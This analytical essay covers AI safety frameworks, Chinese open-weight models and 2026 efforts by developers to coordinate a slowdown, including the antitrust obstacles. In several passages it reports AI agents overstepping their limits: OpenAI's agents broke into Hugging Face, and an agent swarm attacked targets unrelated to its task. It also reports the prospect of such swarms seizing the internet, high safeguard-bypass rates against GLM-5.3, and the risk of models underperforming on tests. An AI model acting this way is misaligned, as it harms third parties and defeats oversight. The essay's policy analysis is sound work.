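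Thirteen Chinese companies signed further commitments in February 2026 on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. That month CAICT also expanded its safety tests to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks, and CAICT has usually published results without naming the companies. Customers can't tell from anonymous results which developer did badly, so the results put no pressure on any developer to catch up.

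The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western framework is one that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote with Concordia AI in 2025. It analyses each danger by where people use a model, who might cause harm and which abilities they would need. It calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release when a model crosses a yellow line, and for a halt to development or release when a model crosses a red line.

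The laboratory applied the scheme itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulation. The laboratory published a new edition of the tests under the same title in February 2026 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

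Like METR, the laboratory and Concordia AI offer developers a template, but no Chinese company has yet published its own version. A likely reason is that Chinese developers generally treat safety as legal compliance, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found at China's main AI conference. Chinese regulators have concentrated on information security and keeping content within state rules, so a company can satisfy them without a plan for catastrophic risks. Several people at the conference also blamed American limits on computing power, which they said left less for safety tests.

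### Do non-adopters pay a price?

American companies make heavy use of models from developers without frameworks. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), published in The Record, covers a seven-month investigation by two congressional committees. Its main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

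According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Both download the weights and run them on servers in the United States.

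Alibaba's free models weaken the race-to-the-top argument because a developer loses no revenue when a customer stops using a free model. Even a customer that cared a great deal about safety frameworks would therefore have little power over Alibaba.

Paying customers have not avoided these developers either. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 models (*Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity*, 2026).

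Investors have been just as relaxed about Z.ai's lack of a framework. That June, Chang reported in the South China Morning Post that Z.ai's shares had risen nearly 820 percent since their January listing. The shares rose by a third in one day when the release of GLM-5.2 coincided with an American order suspending leading US models overseas. Anthropic had released one of those models, Fable 5, with extra safeguards. For at least a few days, Z.ai gained from a restriction on a developer that had a framework.

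There seems to be no public case of a customer or platform refusing a model because its developer had no safety framework. Refusals have happened for other reasons. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over privacy. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that his company barred its staff from using the app, citing concerns about data security and propaganda. Microsoft continued to offer DeepSeek's R1 model on its cloud platform.

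Governments could impose larger penalties. The congressional committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and Z.ai is already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. Chinese companies care about such measures, and Asia Society found that removal from the list was the goodwill gesture they requested most. But these penalties depend mainly on a developer's nationality and alleged military ties. A Chinese company with an excellent framework would face the same ban, so the threat of a ban gives it no reason to write one.

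### When the least careful developer sets the risk

The most serious objection to voluntary frameworks is that one non-adopter can undo everyone else's work. Suppose four developers block 95 percent of requests for help with cyberattacks and a fifth, equally capable, blocks almost none. The attackers will use the fifth developer's model, so they are no worse off if the other four raise their rate to 99 percent.

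How much the careful developers achieve depends on how long the careless one takes to catch up. Suppose attackers with unrestricted access to a new ability do 10 units of damage a month until defenders repair the weaknesses it exposes, which takes 12 months. The careful developers give defenders access immediately and keep attackers out completely.

| Months until an unprotected model catches up | Total damage |
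|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 3 | 90 |
| 6 | 60 |
| 12 or more | 0 |

If an attack causes 10 units of damage a month until repairs are finished, and repairs take a year, a six-month lead prevents 60 units, or half the damage. If repairs took ten years, the same lead would still prevent 60 units, but only 5 percent of the total. The lead is therefore worth more against software flaws, which people can often patch quickly, than against biological weapons, where defences such as vaccines and stockpiles may take years.

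Anthropic tried to use its lead by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It was the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities about five months after that release. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models.

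Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Z.ai's two-week delay resembled a staged release but gave defenders little time. In the example, that delay would prevent 5 units of damage.

Public weights make late adoption much harder to correct. A company that runs its own model can add a filter later, close an abusive account or withdraw the model after complaints. It can do none of this to copies that people have already downloaded, as Hall describes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Stripping out GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China.

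The same committees cite South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions within days in the autumn of 2026, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models are not the strongest available, so a lead at the frontier does not protect against some attacks, which need only older capabilities.

Open weights also help defenders. Moonshot argues that more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention, and Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders benefit. In the example, that would shorten the 12 months of repairs, but it would not help much with dangers that have no patch.

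A non-adopter could also lead others to lower their standards. GLM-5.3 looks like the case OpenAI's competitor clause describes, but OpenAI has tightened its safeguards since the model came out.

### When the most capable developer sets the risk

Other dangers come from the most advanced developers. If a company builds a system that can automate AI research and then loses control of it, a less capable rival's lack of a framework makes no difference. Defenders of frameworks can therefore reply that most of the risk comes from a few leading developers, nearly all of which have frameworks. The Hugging Face attack supports this reply, since it came from a model that OpenAI was testing internally.

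A careless follower still adds risk if it eventually builds the same kind of system. Suppose that building the system carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without safeguards and a 2 percent chance with them, and that each developer's risk is independent.

| Who has safeguards | One follower | Seven followers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19% | 57% |
| Only the leader | 12% | 53% |
| Everyone | 4% | 15% |

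With a single follower, the leader's care achieves almost half of what universal safeguards would, whereas in the cyberattack case an equally capable careless developer cancels the leader's work completely. But with seven followers, the leader's care makes little difference. That number is plausible, since *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights.

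These figures leave out anything people learn along the way. If the leader encounters the danger first, deals with it and shares its methods, the followers' risk could fall even if they have no framework. The leader might also use its system to strengthen defences against the followers' systems. Both possibilities depend on how long the leader stays ahead.

### How far behind are the open models?

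Estimates for cyber ability vary with the task.

| Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, at some kinds of bug-finding | About two months |
| GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, at building complete attacks | About five months |
| GLM-5.3 with the best closed models, on an index of cyber tests | Six to seven months |

The last figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. It is probably the best guide to overall ability because it combines several tests. The congressional committees argue that people can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in this area. The figures differ less than that suggests, since both five and seven months give defenders less than a year.

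A developer can also match one ability of the leading models and still trail them overall. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

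The gap may be even smaller in programming. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* placed the model roughly at the frontier on coding-agent tests in August 2026, ahead of some leading American models on a few of them. The comparison covers only released models and predates OpenAI's Astra. American developers also keep stronger models for internal use, so the gap to the most capable existing system is larger than public tests indicate.

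The reply that leading developers pose most of the risk is therefore reasonable for automated AI research, at least for now. Open models trail the leaders' models by about half a year in cyberattack capability, so the leaders' safeguards against cyberattacks mainly delay misuse. None of these estimates covers biological weapons, for which the delay would need to be much longer.

The leaders may also have some influence over the gap. The congressional committees say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models and train their own on them. Interconnects gives more credit to Z.ai's skill at the later stages of training, and Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 by extending that training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. If harvesting explains even part of the followers' progress, better protection against it would slow them. Slower progress by the leaders would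 also slow them, because there would be less to copy.

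## Agreement among developers as an alternative to competition

A careful developer can do little about a rival that ignores its example, and if the careful developer slows down alone, a less careful company may take its place. In 2026 several leading companies therefore began to discuss rules they would all accept together.

Agreeing on a rule with a rival is different from matching its promise unasked. Altman matched Amodei's promise on outside evaluators without negotiating, so OpenAI could later offer less without breaking its word to Anthropic. Under an agreement, the two companies would have decided together what evaluators may see, and each could have objected if the other withheld it. Competitor clauses fall in between, since a company tells the public how it will respond to its rivals but arranges nothing with them.

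### What an agreement adds

The main benefit of an agreement among developers is assurance. A joint rule with checks can remove the distrust that keeps both developers racing in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rule also needs a penalty for breaking it.

An agreement can also give developers a common measure. In their first frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each set a different amount of growth in effective compute as the trigger for new tests. Companies that want to limit their speed together need a shared unit, or each will choose the one that suits it best. Some work on shared measures has begun. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check.

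Companies that agree can also act at the same time. Suppose two developers each need to stop training for four weeks to install better monitoring. If one stops first, its rival gets a four-week head start on the next release and may decide not to stop at all. If both stop for the same four weeks, neither falls behind.

### What an agreement needs

In April 2026, Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why agreement among AI developers should be so hard, given that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk and are few enough to meet in one room.

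One difficulty is verification. Inspectors can walk through an aircraft factory or a uranium enrichment plant, but developers train models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out. How quickly the others discover cheating matters a great deal. Suppose two developers agree to slow down for a year. A developer that secretly races gains 2 a month until its rival finds out. The agreement then collapses, which costs the cheat 3 a month for the rest of the year. If discovery takes *t* months, cheating is worth

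2*t* − 3(12 − *t*),

which is positive only when *t* is more than 7.2. An evaluator who notices after three months turns cheating into a loss of 21, while one who needs nine months leaves the cheat 9 better off. A fixed end date also causes trouble, because a developer that starts cheating in the last few weeks has almost nothing left to lose.

Membership is another difficulty. If an agreement leaves out a capable developer, that developer can overtake the members. But each new member brings its own interests, and large members may write rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

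Developers also have to settle the terms of any agreement. In a June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It added that for a pause to be credible, developers have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Even if they could settle these terms, competition law might forbid the agreement.

### What companies did in 2026 and what they proposed

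| Date | Done | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| July | 1,386 employees of AI companies sign a statement | An international effort to build tools for pacing |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | Tools for coordinating pauses between companies and countries |
| September 12 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for outside evaluators | Limits on speed across democratic countries, then a deal with China |
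| September | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hold talks | A standards body by early 2027 |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord | Giving the accord legal force |
| November 9 | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | Outside testing and shared alerts about incidents |
| November | Anthropic takes some steps voluntarily | A law with speed limits (Amodei); shared thresholds (OpenAI, November 30) |
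| December 4 | Anthropic publishes a paper on measuring capability | None |

The entries under "Done" are mostly signatures, promises and talks. OpenAI's pause, made without an agreement, is the clearest case of a company giving up speed.

#### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It was presented as a statement from employees, but the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They warned that companies were close to automating AI research and that progress might outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They explained that nobody was holding back because each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

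The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the political climate might be the reason. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few published rules, and had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

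Signatories disagreed about who should begin. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao of Meta thought the effort would work only if it was international. Schulman also said he signed to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows of the concern and knows that the others know. Although the statement bound no company, it provided a modest form of assurance, since a chief scientist who wants to slow down can now name counterparts at rival companies who may want the same.

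#### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's pause in August tested whether another developer would follow one that slowed its own work. Right after the breach, OpenAI had stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and it restarted them case by case. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

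Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, in which case it had no need to pause. When OpenAI announced the pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry should start building tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries.

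#### Amodei's essay and the replies

OpenAI was already moving toward joint rules before Amodei wrote. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI on September 9 to building voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". He also asked governments to set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. That week, Oreskovic reports, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and coordinate with other companies, though he was not sure they would all agree.

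In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that, since the summer, AI had sped up the building of its own successors. The second was that the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together like a fanatical group and attacked targets unrelated to its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

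Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outside evaluators confirm it, but he did not propose to halt training. He thought an extra year or two for research on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside every company, common standards and speed limits in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the deal he had in mind for the last step would ban uses such as designing biological weapons, require tests before release and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

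Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the call for a slowdown. Asked in an interview why he didn't get into a room with the other three and make a plan, Altman said, "I think that will happen". Oreskovic noted that it was unclear whether a pact would mean a moratorium or just a slower pace, and how the companies would monitor each other. In November, Altman's and Amodei's companies were still proposing limits on speed, so the pact Altman hinted at had evidently not settled the matter.

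#### Talks on a standards body

The talks that went furthest were about testing and auditing. In July, Hassabis had called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing the idea before Amodei's essay appeared.

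Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA works under a federal regulator, and the three companies originally wanted federal oversight too. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李) reports that the White House drafted an executive order but dropped it after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

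Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for a shared standards body without government oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. 李 adds that it would also define how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes of METR, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

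As of late September, the companies had not explained how the body would enforce anything, or whether it would run tests itself or leave them to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models, who would be included only if their models became capable enough. The body would therefore start with companies that already have frameworks and leave out Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models worry the others most.

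Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a smaller competitor, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for AI guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Cohere had taken part in voluntary safety work itself by signing the Seoul commitments and publishing a framework.

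#### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Broader agreements tended to require less. Meta signed the White House accord of September 29 even though Zuckerberg had opposed the standards body. The accord calls for audits, internal controls and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

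On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The alerts could help with verification, because a company that hears quickly about a rival's accident learns something about how that rival works. But the agreement does not include two of the strongest developers or the two governments that matter most to pacing.

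#### Thresholds, speed limits and how to measure them

OpenAI's November 30 proposal for agreed limits on every developer addressed the lack of common thresholds. Amodei had similar aims in the second part of his essay that month, but he outlined a law. The outline's five principles were risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had taken some voluntary steps toward them. Amodei still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

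Developers who agree to limit the pace of AI development need a way to measure it, and Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, shows why computing power is a poor measure. Better methods have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, the point at which California's law begins to apply. If developers agreed to no more than double their computing power each year, but better methods made each unit of it three times as useful, effective compute could still grow sixfold a year. A limit based on what models can do would avoid this problem, but developers would have to agree on the tests and trust each other not to make a model underperform on them.

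### Why competition law gets in the way

American competition law treats companies that agree with each other differently from companies that independently match each other's conduct. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms (the rule of reason). But they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

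He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it. Other developers pause work on similar models until somebody finds a solution. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
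| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise each other to pause | High, because a court could condemn it outright |

The race to the top is the legally safe option. Measures that would make developers keep to a pause, such as commitments, notifications, checks and penalties, are also the evidence a court would use to find an illegal agreement.

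Courts may not accept safety as a defense for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials decide.

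The first lawsuit came nine days after Amodei's essay. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. The public statements may fall well short of an agreement, but the suit shows that even discussing one carries legal risk.

AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to protect themselves from competition (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at once (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).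 Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but accepted that safety talks could go ahead under a suitable structure.

In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested narrower remedies, either a legal safe harbour like the one that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks, or official guidance that courts should apply the rule of reason to good-faith safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one of the positions it offered them was that no exemption is needed.

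Shared tests and incident reports can probably fit within existing antitrust law. A joint limit on the speed of development is much harder to fit, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. A statute imposing the limit would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, objects to letting companies set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei means what he writes and that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that every part of the plan would benefit the company. He also expects Anthropic to revise the plan if it gets in the company's way.

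Karpf's main example is Amodei's comparison between evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept those supervisors, under threat of heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. He argues that they will eventually apply for jobs at the developer if they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, and will depend on the developer if it pays them equally well.

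METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment, which partly addresses the concern about its independence. But Anthropic still has power over METR, because it can redact the findings and could withdraw access. Amodei's plan also relies less on self-regulation than Karpf suggests, since Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company and later outlined a law. Karpf replies that the law would then require what Anthropic already does. That is a fair worry about who drafts the rules, but it would apply to any company that moves first and hopes regulation will follow.

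Governments disagree about how much to leave to industry. Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on September 22, while the White House told companies to settle standards among themselves first. But officials in the same administration rejected the legal protection that companies said they needed for the most ambitious kind of agreement.

### Two readings of the turn to agreement

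On one reading, competition on safety made agreement among developers easier. The three companies planning the standards body were also the first three to publish frameworks. The body would start from promises that companies made voluntarily, and the evaluators that Anthropic invited in on its own could later verify compliance with a joint rule. Amodei describes his plan as a way to encourage a race to the top, not a replacement for it.

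This reading has weak points. The three are also among the largest developers, so they might have led any talks. Meta had a framework with all of METR's elements and still opposed the body, so years of publishing frameworks had not produced agreement even among the companies that published them. Hassabis borrowed his model from finance, not from safety frameworks.

On the other reading, the leaders have conceded that competition was not enough. The July signatories said that competitive pressure stops any one company from slowing down, and Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Amodei maintains that the race to the top is a powerful counterweight, but he now wants a law to limit the speed of development. He also admits that a company can do more to raise others' standards if it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up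 the whole field.

The concession is smaller than it sounds, because METR and Anthropic both expected from the beginning that governments would have to step in. Rivals had copied documents, tests and filters, which mostly leave a company free to move as fast as before. In 2026 the question became whether they would also copy a slowdown. When OpenAI slowed down in August, its closest competitor said it had no need to do the same.

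The timing doesn't fit either reading especially well. The July statement, OpenAI's pause and Amodei's essay all followed the attack on Hugging Face, and each cited either the attack or the rapid automation of AI research that made such incidents more worrying. Without the attack, the same companies, with the same frameworks, might still have been competing on safety without discussing an agreement on speed.
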